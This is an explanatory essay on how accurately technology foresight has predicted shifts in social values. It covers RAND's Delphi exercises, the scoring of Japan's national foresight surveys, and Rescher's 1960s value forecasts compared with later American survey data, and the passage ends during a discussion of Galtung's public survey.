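# How well technology foresight has anticipated changes in social values

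## What counts as anticipating a value shift?

Technology foresight is an organised attempt to explore long-term technological futures and their social effects in order to guide present decisions. It grew out of military planning. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces, which surveyed wartime technology and recommended further research. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a US National Research Council report, describes *Toward New Horizons* as arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that began by advising the US Air Force, continued this work, and companies and civilian agencies also took it up during the 1960s and 1970s.

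Technology foresight practitioners wanted to predict more than when new machines would arrive. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) justified RAND's best-known exercise partly by the need to prepare for the social consequences of technology. These include changes in what people value, and so in what they will accept, resent or want the law to protect. Such changes are easy to recognise afterwards but hard to specify beforehand, so any judgement of foresight depends on what counts as having anticipated one.

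### Forecasts, scenarios and the Delphi survey

A forecast states that something will happen, preferably with a date or a probability. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen. A technology assessment is a study, usually for a legislature, of a technology's likely consequences and the policy options it raises, and it may contain both forecasts and scenarios. As Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) describe them in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, scenario planners believe there are so many possible futures that one can speak only of plausibility, whereas forecasters are willing to speak of probability.

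The Delphi survey is a forecasting method. Its organisers question anonymous experts in two or more rounds, sending them the group's previous answers with each new round. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, presented the design as a remedy for the faults of committees. Anonymity weakens the influence of dominant people. Controlled feedback between rounds keeps out irrelevant discussion. A statistical summary of the final answers, usually the median, eases the pressure to conform, because members may still disagree at the end.

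Gordon and Helmer's exercise is an example of the procedure. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those 82, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

The science panel's first questionnaire asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, each member spread the probability of every item over a series of future periods, with "never" as an option. The organisers used these answers to work out the year by which each member gave an item an even chance, then took the panel's median year and its quartiles, the two years that enclose the middle half of the answers. For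 reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

In the third questionnaire, the organisers announced a consensus on ten items and invited objections. They also reopened 17 of the other 39, rewording some, and asked members whose answers were far from the majority's to give their reasons. In the fourth, they showed the whole panel those reasons and asked for new estimates. Other organisers stop when the group agrees or when the answers stop changing.

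One of the 49 items was partly about morals. It began as popular use of "personality control drugs", and by the third round the wording required that such use be "socially widely accepted". The median date first moved from 2050 to 2000, but Gordon and Helmer could not tell why, since both the wording and the panel's membership had changed. Before the last round, a minority argued that acceptance would take fifty years or more, partly because hostile public reaction would cause delays. After the panel read this argument, the median moved to 1983. In their sketch of the world of 1984, Gordon and Helmer then wrote that the use of such drugs would be widespread and widely accepted. The panel had given a single date for both when chemists could supply the drugs and when the public would approve of them, and the only moral argument raised was treated only as a reason for delay.

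### Values, attitudes, norms and laws

A value is something that people hold to be worth protecting or pursuing, such as privacy, and that they use to judge actions and institutions. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, add that values carry over from earlier experience and that a society shares them only to some extent. An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, and a law is a rule that the state enforces. Somebody may value privacy, dislike a shop's loyalty card, expect friends not to read over her shoulder and live under a data protection act, and any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

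Researchers measure attitudes, values and norms in different ways. For attitudes, they put the same survey question to comparable samples year after year. For values, psychologists ask people how important broad aims are as guides in their lives; the psychologist Shalom Schwartz uses ten, which he considers universal. For norms, researchers ask people about others, and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes what people believe others do from what they believe others think one ought to do. Changes in law are easy to date and document, but they can be poor evidence of a value shift, because a legislature may act for a small, well-organised group while most voters have no view.

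Attitudes can differ widely from norms. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) cites Bicchieri's example of female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where surveys find low support for the practice but it remains widespread. People may privately disapprove but assume that everyone else approves, and fear being punished if they don't comply. A forecaster who correctly predicted these attitudes could still have misjudged what families would do.

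### Kinds of value change

A value shift is a lasting change in which values a society holds, how it ranks them, or what it thinks they require. Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three ways values change when technology unsettles a situation.

Value dynamism is the reinterpretation of an existing value in a particular case. One example is Google Glass, the camera-equipped glasses introduced in 2013. Google understood privacy as wearers' control over their own data. But people nearby could not tell whether the camera was on, and they began to talk about privacy in other terms, such as the courtesy of being left unobserved in public.

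In value adaptation, a new interpretation of a value spreads beyond the original case and changes the value in general. One example is the right to be forgotten. Because the internet preserved what people posted, a teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photograph showing alcohol bottles. In 2014, after many such disputes, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Google in a Spanish case, and Europe recognised a right to demand the removal of material that misrepresents a person.

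Value emergence is the arrival of a value that people did not previously hold in general form. Van de Poel and Kudina give sustainability as an example. German foresters had a word for it in 1713, but it became a common standard of judgement only after the environmental disasters of the twentieth century and the UN-commissioned Brundtland report of 1987.

The boundaries are not sharp, as van de Poel and Kudina admit. The right to be forgotten, for example, could be called a new balance between old values, because Britain had allowed some old convictions to lapse from view since 1974. On Schwartz's theory, emergence is impossible because the ten values are fixed and only their order changes, so sustainability would have to be an older concern that rose in rank. For judging foresight, it is more useful to distinguish changes that stay local from changes that last. Dynamism alone does not count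 as a value shift, and neither does a temporary reordering. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, health and safety gained weight against privacy and economic welfare, but that change later partly reversed.

Theories also differ on how long a real shift takes. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart holds that people form their values before adulthood, so societies change mainly as generations replace one another. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede estimated that cultural change takes 50 to 100 years unless an extreme event intervenes. Other studies have found faster change. If Inglehart and Hofstede are right, people running a foresight exercise with a twenty-year horizon should expect attitudes and laws to change well before the underlying values do.

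### Three levels of commitment

Statements about future values differ in how specific they are. In issue identification, an analyst names a value that a technology will put under pressure, without predicting which way opinion will move. In a directional forecast, the analyst predicts whether a value or attitude will gain or lose support. In a quantified forecast, the analyst predicts how far a measured attitude will move and by when.

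| Level | The same worry | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Issue identification | "Computer records will raise serious questions about privacy." | No later state of opinion |
| Directional forecast | "By 2000 a larger share of adults will object to firms keeping computer records on them." | A share that stays level or falls |
| Quantified forecast | "By 2000, 70 per cent of adults will object, up from 40 per cent now." | A share well away from 70 per cent |

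The top sentence will be true whatever the public comes to think. If people grow angry about the records, questions of privacy have arisen. If they hand over their data without concern, commentators will ask why nobody minds, which also raises questions of privacy. The other two sentences could turn out to be false. A hedged forecast such as "computers may make people more protective of their privacy" is also compatible with both outcomes, so it belongs with issue identification.

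Scorers of technology forecasts have used stricter rules. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) discarded statements too vague to check, such as "growing role of information", and changed "it is possible that" to "will" before experts graded each forecast on a scale from 0 to 1. Applied to values, the first rule would discard much of what assessments contain, and the second would make their claims more certain than the writers intended. It is fairer to keep the vague statements and credit them only with issue identification.

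A forecast that could have failed but did not shows skill only if it also beats a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Suppose that in the invented case 58 per cent of adults objected in 2000. The forecast of 70 per cent missed by 12 points. Assuming no change would have given 40 per cent and missed by 18, so the analyst did better than that baseline. But if objections had already been rising by 0.8 points a year, extending the trend would have given 60 per cent and missed by 2.

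*Future Indices*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites Philip Tetlock and his colleagues for the point that questions specific enough to score rule out the "big" ones. Whether values will shift is a big question. For example, the share of adults who object to firms keeping records on them could hold steady for decades while people's idea of what privacy requires changed completely, as it began to with Google Glass. A quantified forecast of that share would miss the change.

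### Traps in scoring

Anyone who reads an old report knows what happened afterwards. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates three effects of knowing the outcome: people misremember their earlier judgements, see the outcome as inevitable, and think they could have foreseen it. In the experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants rated the actual outcome about 61 per cent likely under hindsight instructions and about 50 per cent under foresight instructions. Even those who began with the hindsight instructions lowered their ratings by almost ten points when given the foresight instructions. A scorer who deliberately judges a statement as of the date it was written can therefore probably correct some of the bias, and it helps to set the scoring rule before looking up the outcome.

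Famous hits also distort the record, because people remember and reprint the predictions that came true. In 2014 newspapers praised the forecasts Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier, yet Kott and Perconti know of no quantitative check on them. Evaluators can avoid this bias by first choosing an exercise for its standing or sponsor, then scoring every forecast in it.

A long list of worries is likely to match at least one later conflict by chance. If each worry has a one-in-ten chance of a match, independently of the others, the chance that a list of 30 contains at least one match is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. One match on such a list therefore deserves almost no credit. Credit should depend on the share of the listed worries that came true, the share of later conflicts that the list contained, and whether its writers gave the worries that came true more space than the others.

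Some forecasts also change what they forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act so that it comes true. His illustration, which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, was a run on a bank. A warning can also defeat itself. When a panellist raised the problem, Gordon and Helmer treated it formally. Let f(x) be the probability of an event once someone has announced that its probability is x. If the announcement has no effect, f(x) is the same for every x. If it has an effect, the forecaster can look for a value x₀ at which f(x₀) = x₀ and announce that. An honest forecast therefore remains possible, but this does not help a scorer who sees only the outcome. For values, it helps to judge the forecast of harm separately from the forecast of what people will care about. If an assessment warns that computers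 will destroy privacy and a legislature responds with a strict law, the forecast of harm has failed, but a forecast that people would care more about privacy may have come true.

### Is foresight meant to be right?

Many practitioners would reject scoring foresight at all, because they say it exists to prepare people. Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" for mapping out possible futures and "predicting" for trying to name a single one. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, Rowe and Wright (2011) argue in *The Delphi technique* that accuracy may be the wrong benchmark and that the consensus a panel reaches along the way may be worth more. The National Research Council committee holds that a forecast succeeds if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it, whether or not it was accurate.

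This is partly right, because a scenario that never happened is not a false statement, and a government may gain a good deal from rehearsing a crisis that it then avoids. But the committee's own test depends on results, and it concedes that nobody can tell whether a decision was good without historical perspective. Consensus is a doubtful substitute for that test because a panel can agree on the wrong thing, and the committee notes the worry that the Delphi method's push for agreement suppresses useful information. Scenarios and scores can also be used together. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes to reconcile them, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative has since published a method that combines them, *Integrated strategic forecasting*.

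Preparation can be judged because it is always for something in particular. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel put dates on direct links from shops to banks that would record transactions, on tax computers with access to all business records, and on centralised wiretapping. Gordon and Helmer then listed four areas that would need a major effort if the world was to avoid disaster: war, the unfair distribution of resources, mass unemployment through automation, and eugenics. They did not include privacy. That omission counts even if none of their warnings was false, because a government that followed the list would have prepared for those four conflicts but not for the one over personal records.

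## How accurate have foresight surveys been about technology itself?

A panel can miss a conflict over values because it never foresaw the technology behind it, or because it foresaw the technology but misjudged how people would respond to it. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how well such panels forecast technology alone. The longest record comes from Japan, whose government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has conducted it since the fifth survey in 1992. According to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), no other country has kept up such surveys without a break.

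Each survey looks about thirty years ahead. The organisers write hundreds of "topics", each a sentence about something researchers might discover, build or bring into wide use. They ask experts in two rounds how important each topic is and when it will happen. The 1971 survey had 644 topics and 2,482 responses, and the 1992 survey had 1,149 topics and 2,385 responses. In 1971 the experts expected direct access to overseas databanks by 1987 and a worldwide network for booking transport and hotel rooms by 1980.

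### The Japanese score, with and without partial credit

For the ninth survey, in 2009, twelve expert panels reviewed the topics of the first five and classed about 70 per cent as fully or partially realised. A topic counted as partially realised if some of its contents had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not others. The panels did not compare expected and actual years, because the actual year is sometimes hard to determine. A topic expected to arrive in 1987 that arrived in 2008 therefore counted the same as one that arrived on time.

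Most of the forecasts in the 70 per cent were only partly realised. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), a Japanese research body, published separate figures for fully and partly realised forecasts in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011). The figures show what had been realised roughly twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | Full and partial together |
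|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

Averaged over the five surveys, about 72 per cent of topics had come true at least partly, and 19 per cent had come true fully. If a partial realisation earns half a point, the score is about 45 per cent. Twenty years is early to judge a thirty-year survey, and Yokoo found that the share of fully realised topics rises over time. But the share that had not come true at all, about 30 per cent, did not shrink.

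The institute points to a change in the questions, rather than a loss of skill, to explain the fall in full realisation from 28 to 10 per cent. Topics about the widespread use of a technology made up 19 per cent of the list in 1971, 31 per cent in 1982 and 27 per cent in 1992. Whether a technology spreads depends on social conditions, and judges find it hard to say when it has spread enough, so they often settle on "partially realised". The score is therefore least reliable for the topics that depend most on what people want.

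The judging panels could also be generous. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that the panels thought had arrived more than five years early, though all thirteen were only partially realised. One was that scientists would clarify the neurobiological foundation of human emotion. Another was that human efforts would help to balance the earth's heat budget, and it is hard to see in what sense that had happened by the end of 2009.

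The institute, 未来工学研究所, has since assessed the surveys of the 1990s for NISTEP too. Its *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) examined 1,596 topics, nearly all from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, plus 147 from 1992 that earlier judges had found unrealised. The researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, asked NISTEP's network of experts about the topics they could not settle, and took the results to specialists in each field. They again found that about 70 per cent of topics had been fully or partly realised. One of their three grounds for partial credit was that a topic had an unclear definition but had come true to some extent.

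### Why topics failed

The 2009 panels also recorded why topics had not come true, and technical difficulty was the most common reason. Social problems and weak demand accounted for a relatively large share of the failures from the 1971 and 1977 surveys, in which many topics had a social side. Technical difficulty accounted for a larger share in later surveys, probably more because the organisers gradually added more basic science topics than because Japanese society changed.

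Even so, some of the later failures were social. In 1992 experts expected organ transplants in Japan to approach the European and American level by 2001. They also expected standards for using genetically modified organisms in the open environment by 2006, and a working method of disposing of high-level nuclear waste by 2009. All three forecasts failed, and the panels blamed social problems. Surgeons abroad were already performing transplants at the rate the topic described, so a lack of technical knowledge was not the forecasters' main problem. But "social problem" can mean legal delay, institutional weakness or moral objection, and the evaluation does not show which of these the experts had misjudged.

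In the best-known miss, the technology arrived earlier than forecast. In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from a somatic cell (a body cell other than an egg or sperm). Experts answering Japan's sixth survey shortly before had forecast that livestock would be cloned from somatic cells in 2015. Experts surveyed in 1971 had come closer, forecasting that a technique for producing genetically uniform laboratory animals from somatic cells would exist by 2000.

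Yokoo blames the use of the median, which can hide a minority with more accurate forecasts. This is plausible, but Yokoo gives no figures for how many respondents expected cloning sooner. Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, later suggested a better balance between majority and minority opinions. Experts may also have tended to be cautious about biology. In the 1992 survey, they dated 46 life science topics after 2010, and 29 of these had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. The cloning topic covered only the technique, so even an exact date would not have helped a government predict how people would react to a cloned sheep.

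### Other scorers and stricter rules

Accuracy scores from outside Japan vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from how a correct forecast is defined. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed technical innovations that they expected by 2000, alongside forecasts of cultural trends. Richard Albright scored the innovations in 2002. Forecasts in computing and communications were far more accurate than the rest, which Albright attributed to steady gains in capability and falling costs that were already visible in 1967.

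Fye and colleagues (2013) applied the strictest rule on dates in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They accepted a forecast only if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1997 for 2015 has a window of about five years each way, so Dolly falls well outside it. The 1971 forecast for 2000 has a window of nearly nine years each way, which includes Dolly if a sheep counts as a laboratory animal. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the length of the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Expert judgement produced the most forecasts that came true, on time or not, which fits the Japanese pattern.

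Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists judge 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, taken from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. A technology counted as achieved if someone anywhere in the developed world had built and tested a complete system, put it on sale or begun to use it, even experimentally. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command scored an average of 0.87 out of 1, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti also summarise a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) of 18 developments in mental health care. In 1981, forecasters had predicted that nine of these would occur and nine would not.

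| Scorer | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as a hit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISTEP's panels, in Yokoo | Delphi topics, 1971–1992 | Up to about 30 years | Full or partial realisation, whatever the date | About 70% |
| Albright | Innovations listed in 1967 | 33 years | Correct for the year 2000 | About 80% in computing and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts made by many methods | 1–10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
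| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts made by many methods | 11 years and over | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, 1990s | 20–29 years | A complete system by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Mental health care, 1981 | 30 years | Correct on whether it occurred | 72% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the forecasters, because the results depend on the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti's 81 statements score 0.76 on average. Their success rate is 81 per cent if every statement rated at least half true counts as a hit, and 89 per cent if a statement only has to have pointed to a promising line of research.

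Most of the studies also lack a baseline. The mental health care study has a natural baseline, because each answer was yes or no. Tossing a coin for each of the 18 answers would get nine right on average, and 13 or more only about 5 per cent of the time, so the panel probably had some skill. For the Japanese topics, nobody knows how many items on a list drawn up by an interested newspaper reader would have come true.

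### Doubts about the method

Sackman (1974), one of RAND's own researchers, examined about 150 Delphi studies in *Delphi Assessment* and measured the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, including those of the American Psychological Association. He found considerable evidence that experts and lay people often gave indistinguishable answers. He also objected that questions were vague, that panellists gave snap judgements on complex matters, and that what the organisers called consensus was "manipulated group suggestion". He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be scientifically sound.

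Sackman admitted that he had suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He complained that nobody checked Delphi answers against outside evidence, and the Japanese evaluations have since done so, though only by a loose standard. They do not address his complaint about experts, because no lay comparison group answered the same questions. He also noted that organisers had begun to use Delphi to forecast human attitudes and values, where outside evidence is harder to find.

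Doubts about foresight surveys persist. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, reviewed national-scale exercises with an average of about 2,000 participants and up to about 450 items. They found problems with how organisers summarised the numbers between rounds and reported them at the end. Organisers seldom asked participants for their reasons, and often handled them poorly when they did. Belton and colleagues suspect the cause is political, because sponsors need to show that a great many experts took part. The missing reasons matter for any topic with a moral side, such as RAND's item on personality drugs, because without them organisers cannot tell whether respondents were thinking about chemistry or public opinion.

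### What the scores can say about values

Forecasts about information technology have been strong, which is the most useful result for the rest of the inquiry. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found this, and Yokoo reports a high rate of full realisation in the same field. Japanese experts described online booking and remote databanks decades before most households had them. So if an assessment of computing missed a change in what people wanted from privacy, ignorance of the technology is a weak excuse.

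The scores are much less useful for estimating how well anyone forecasts values, because the scoring rules mostly leave out people's reactions. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored whether armies had adopted a technology. Washida and Yahata (2020), in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, observe that Delphi scores in Japan count a topic as realized once a company or laboratory has introduced the product, however few people use it. They contrast this with a 1991 government forecast that put the Japanese market for personal communications at about $2 billion in 2000 and $5 billion in 2010. Personal mobile phones alone brought in about $10 billion in 1999 and more than $20 billion by 2005. The forecasters had identified the market but underestimated how much people would want the product.

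A forecast that a technology will change a value must be right about both the technology and the change in opinion. Suppose a panel has a 70 per cent chance of being right that the technology will arrive, a figure that includes credit for partly correct forecasts. Suppose also that, if the technology does arrive, the panel has a 50 per cent chance of naming the direction in which opinion will move. The whole forecast then has a 35 per cent chance of being correct.

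The scores also leave out technologies that were not on the lists. Kott and Perconti call their own neglect of technologies that nobody predicted a profound limitation, and Gordon and Helmer conceded in 1964 that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. A value shift that began with an unlisted technology would leave every score above unchanged. The newest Japanese survey will probably leave a similar gap, although NISTEP's organisers took social perspectives into account when they designed it. The invitation to respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), describes some 836 topics reaching to 2055, but the questions it lists concern each topic's importance, its date, Japan's international advantage and what Japan should tackle first.

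In 2019 Washida and Yahata tried to score social change directly. They showed 262 members of the public 20 scenarios of Japanese society, written in earlier years, and asked how far each had become reality. Some scenarios came from conventional technology planning and others from horizon scanning, in which analysts collect small signs of change that do not fit current trends. The horizon-scanning scenarios rated significantly higher, with a predictive value a little over 40 per cent. Eight of them came from a 2009 study that Washida had led. The respondents judged with hindsight and gave their impressions of society in 2019, with no earlier measurement of attitudes for comparison.

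## How did the first direct forecasts of values turn out?

In the second half of the 1960s, a few researchers tried to forecast values directly instead of treating them as a side issue on lists of inventions. The most deliberate attempt was a University of Pittsburgh project that the philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher directed in 1965 and 1966, funded by the Carnegie Corporation and IBM. They published it in 1969 as *Values and the Future*, with a long introduction by the journalist Alvin Toffler.

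In *The Future as an Object of Research*, a 1967 RAND paper, Rescher listed three ways to forecast: extend past trends, build a mathematical model, or ask experts. He thought society was changing too fast for past trends to be a good guide, and nobody had yet built the necessary models, so that left experts. He also called the existing tools for predicting value change "sadly lacking" and proposed collecting better data, including a yearly Social Report to match the President's Economic Report.

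### The Pittsburgh method

Rescher borrowed his theory of value change from economics. *Values and the Future*, a review of his book of the same title in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains the argument. Anyone who truly holds a value will give time, money or effort to it, put up with discomfort for it, or at least speak up for it. They do so because they expect it to benefit themselves or people they care about. Values therefore change mostly because the costs and benefits of holding them change, and much less because somebody refutes them. People may "oversubscribe" to a value, putting in more than it returns, or "undersubscribe". For example, saving leftovers is worthwhile when food is scarce. When food is cheap, the habit takes more time than it is worth, and people let it lapse without deciding that thrift was wrong.

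Under the theory, technology can change values because new machines change what things cost. But as the reviewer complained, Rescher offered no technique for measuring the costs and benefits, so the forecasts had to come from questionnaires and a game.

For the game, Theodore Gordon, co-author of RAND's 1964 study, described twenty developments likely by 2000, including fertility control, a hundred-year life span, personality-control drugs, household robots, weather control and the "preservation of privacy". Two teams of planners then divided resources among the twenty to speed some of them up. One team was told to maximise gross national product and the other to enlarge human freedom, but they made surprisingly similar choices. The reviewer attributed this to the players, who came from IBM, RAND, the National Science Foundation and a Harvard programme on technology, and who held much the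 same values whatever their instructions.

Other players then judged the resulting worlds as if they were living in 2000. Those playing teenagers, poor people and old people preferred the freer world more often than those playing housewives, employed middle-class people or the cultural elite. This shows what well-placed professionals in the 1960s imagined that poor people wanted.

Meanwhile, RAND tested whether the Delphi method could handle values. Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, had two groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, list and rate the qualities they thought important in higher education and in life. The answers clustered around single peaks, the two groups agreed closely, and opinions converged between rounds about as much as they do on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded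 that Delphi is suited to value judgments. But the students were reporting their own current values, so their agreement doesn't show that a panel can predict what people will value in thirty years.

### What Rescher's panel expected

The fullest summary of the Pittsburgh forecasts is in Westinghouse's *Potential Impacts of Cultural Change on the Navy in the 1970's* (1972), a study by the electrical company's research centre for the US Navy. Rescher's Delphi panel expected the next generation of Americans to put slightly more emphasis on fifteen values:

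- pleasure, physical well-being, economic security, convenience, self-fulfilment and leisure
- intelligence, culture, novelty, natural beauty (or the environment) and aesthetic beauty
- equality and civil rights, social justice, peace and internationalism

The panel expected little or no change in another nineteen values, among them privacy, friendship, success, democracy, and law and order. Westinghouse lists no value that the panel expected to become less important. That is suspicious, because values matter mostly when they compete, and a society can't give all of them higher priority at once.

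The best check on these forecasts is a ranking exercise devised by the social psychologist Milton Rokeach. Respondents ranked eighteen "terminal" values, or goals in life, and separately ranked eighteen "instrumental" values, or ways of behaving. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) compared four national surveys that used the terminal list.

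Eleven of the panel's 34 items have a near match on it. In 1981, eight of these ranked within one place of their 1968 position. Equality fell from seventh to twelfth, a sense of accomplishment (the nearest match for success) rose from tenth to seventh, and an exciting life (the nearest for novelty) rose from eighteenth to fifteenth. A forecast of "no change" for every item would have been right about eight. The panel did worse, with five right, or six if a one-place rise for a comfortable life counts. This is a rough test, because the matches are loose and thirteen years is less than half the period in question.

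The panel forecast that equality would rise as a value, but Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach found that it fell more than any other. Over the same years, other surveys recorded large increases in antiracist attitudes, though support for measures to bring about integration was much lower and less steady. In Gallup polls, approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 20 per cent of Americans in 1968 to 64 per cent in 1997. The forecast was therefore right if it was about attitudes, but wrong if it was about how highly people ranked equality among their values.

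The panel's clearest success was the environment. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who named pollution among the country's three most pressing problems tripled between 1965 and 1970, to about half. Support for spending more on the environment was still around 60 per cent in 2000. But the issue was already visible, and Rescher himself listed air and water pollution among society's familiar strains in his 1967 paper.

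### Scoring the closing list

Rescher ended his contribution to the book with a bolder list, which also includes values he expected to decline. The table below compares eighteen of its entries with later American surveys. Apart from Rokeach's rankings, the main series are the General Social Survey (GSS), which has asked Americans about their views since 1972, and the World Values Survey, which began in the early 1980s. For optimism, the only survey used here is a poll from the end of the period, in which Pew Research Center (1999) found 81 per cent of adults optimistic about what the new century held for them and their families, and 70 per cent confident that the country would do well.

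| Value | Forecast | What later surveys found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarianism, internationalism | Rise | Support for an active US role abroad: about two-thirds in 1974, six in ten in 1998 | Missed on internationalism |
| Intellectual virtues | Rise | "Intellectual" is on Rokeach's instrumental list, with no comparable reading after 1971 | Cannot be scored |
| Reasonableness and rationality | Rise | "Logical": the same gap | Cannot be scored |
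| Civic virtues | Rise | Turnout in presidential elections fell from about 61% in 1968 to 51% in 2000 | Probably missed, though this is behaviour |
| Group acceptance | Rise | Social recognition fell to last place of Rokeach's eighteen | Missed |
| Social welfare | Rise | GSS: more people wanted higher health spending in 2000 than in 1973; only about one in five wanted more for "welfare" in either year | Mixed |
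| Social accountability | Rise | No series | Cannot be scored |
| Public service | Rise | No series | Cannot be scored |
| Aesthetic values | Rise | "A world of beauty" stayed near the bottom of Rokeach's list | Missed |
| Patriotism | Fall | World Values Survey: roughly three in four "very proud" in the early 1980s, a little over 70% in 1999 | Weak hit |
| Domestic virtues | Fall | GSS: support for the man earning and the woman keeping house fell from two-thirds in 1977 to about 40% in 2000; "family security" rose to first on Rokeach's list | Depends on the meaning |
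| Responsibility | Fall | "Responsible": no comparable reading after 1971 | Cannot be scored |
| Independence | Fall | Between 1964 and 1984 parents came to prize autonomy in children more | Missed |
| Self-reliance | Fall | GSS: about two-thirds credited hard work for success in both 1973 and 2000 | Missed |
| Economic security | Fall | The share of new college students set on being very well off rose from 39% in 1970 to a record in 1987 | Missed |
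| Property rights, personal liberty | Fall | Freedom stayed third on Rokeach's list | Missed on liberty |
| Faith in progress | Fall | Pew Research Center: majorities expected a cure for cancer; no matching question from the 1960s | Doubtful |
| Optimism | Fall | 81% and 70% optimistic in 1999; no matching question from the 1960s | Doubtful |

Seven forecasts missed outright, five cannot be scored, and only patriotism comes close to a hit. Different survey questions would change some of these judgements. Turnout is a crude measure of civic virtue, and a value can weaken without falling in any ranking. Even so, the misses tend to be in the same direction. Rescher expected Americans to become more collective and less individual, but on most available measures they held steady or moved the other way.

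Most of the people around him expected the same. Rescher (1967), in *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*, examined a list of "Values and Rights" drawn up by the Commission on the Year 2000, a study group of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He noted that the list emphasised social values and left out the traditional virtues of character. In a separate Delphi survey, which Westinghouse also summarises, Gordon and Helmer asked a panel to judge common complaints about American life. The panel thought it "probably true" that values were becoming more social and less individual. It rejected the idea that Americans were becoming less committed to values in general, and disagreed about whether Americans were growing more materialistic.

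These forecasters had good reason for their expectations in the mid-1960s. The US government was fighting a war on poverty and sending Peace Corps volunteers abroad, and Rescher cited both as signs that service was replacing the urge to get ahead. He described this as a trend "whose continuation and intensification can confidently be looked for". Although he had dismissed extrapolation as a method, he relied on it here, without a series of measurements to extend.

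The forecasts for economic security show a second weakness. The panel expected people to value it more, but the closing list had it declining, even though, according to *Reason*, Rescher compiled the list from questionnaire results. A decline would make sense on his own theory, since people who have never been poor may take security for granted. But the forecast of a decline rested on an unstated assumption that prosperity would continue, and it failed when growth slowed after 1973 and students came to care more about money.

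The sociologist Robin Williams, whose work Westinghouse quotes at length, did better on race because he started from a measured trend. Surveys since the Second World War had shown white Americans growing more willing to accept integrated schools and neighbourhoods. Williams correctly expected this to continue despite strong local resistance, but he was too hopeful in thinking it conceivable that racism could cease to be a major theme of American culture within about 25 years.

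### Nine thousand amateurs

The Pittsburgh group had asked specialists, but a European project led by the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung asked the public. Interviewers put nearly 200 questions to about 9,000 people in ten countries, mainly in 1967. *Images of the World in the Year 2000* reported the results. According to the UK Data Service's archive record, which counts eleven countries, respondents were aged 15 to 40. They rated their own lives, their country and the world on a nine-point scale from worst to best, for the present, five years back, five years ahead and the year 2000. They then predicted social trends in their own country, and for most of these the interviewers also recorded whether people hoped for what they predicted. This improved on the Pittsburgh study because it helps to separate forecasts from wishes.

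On the whole, the respondents expected people in 2000 to be less happy and less kind to one another, and they expected more crime and unemployment. Galtung reviewed these answers in 1984 and concluded that the respondents had been right.

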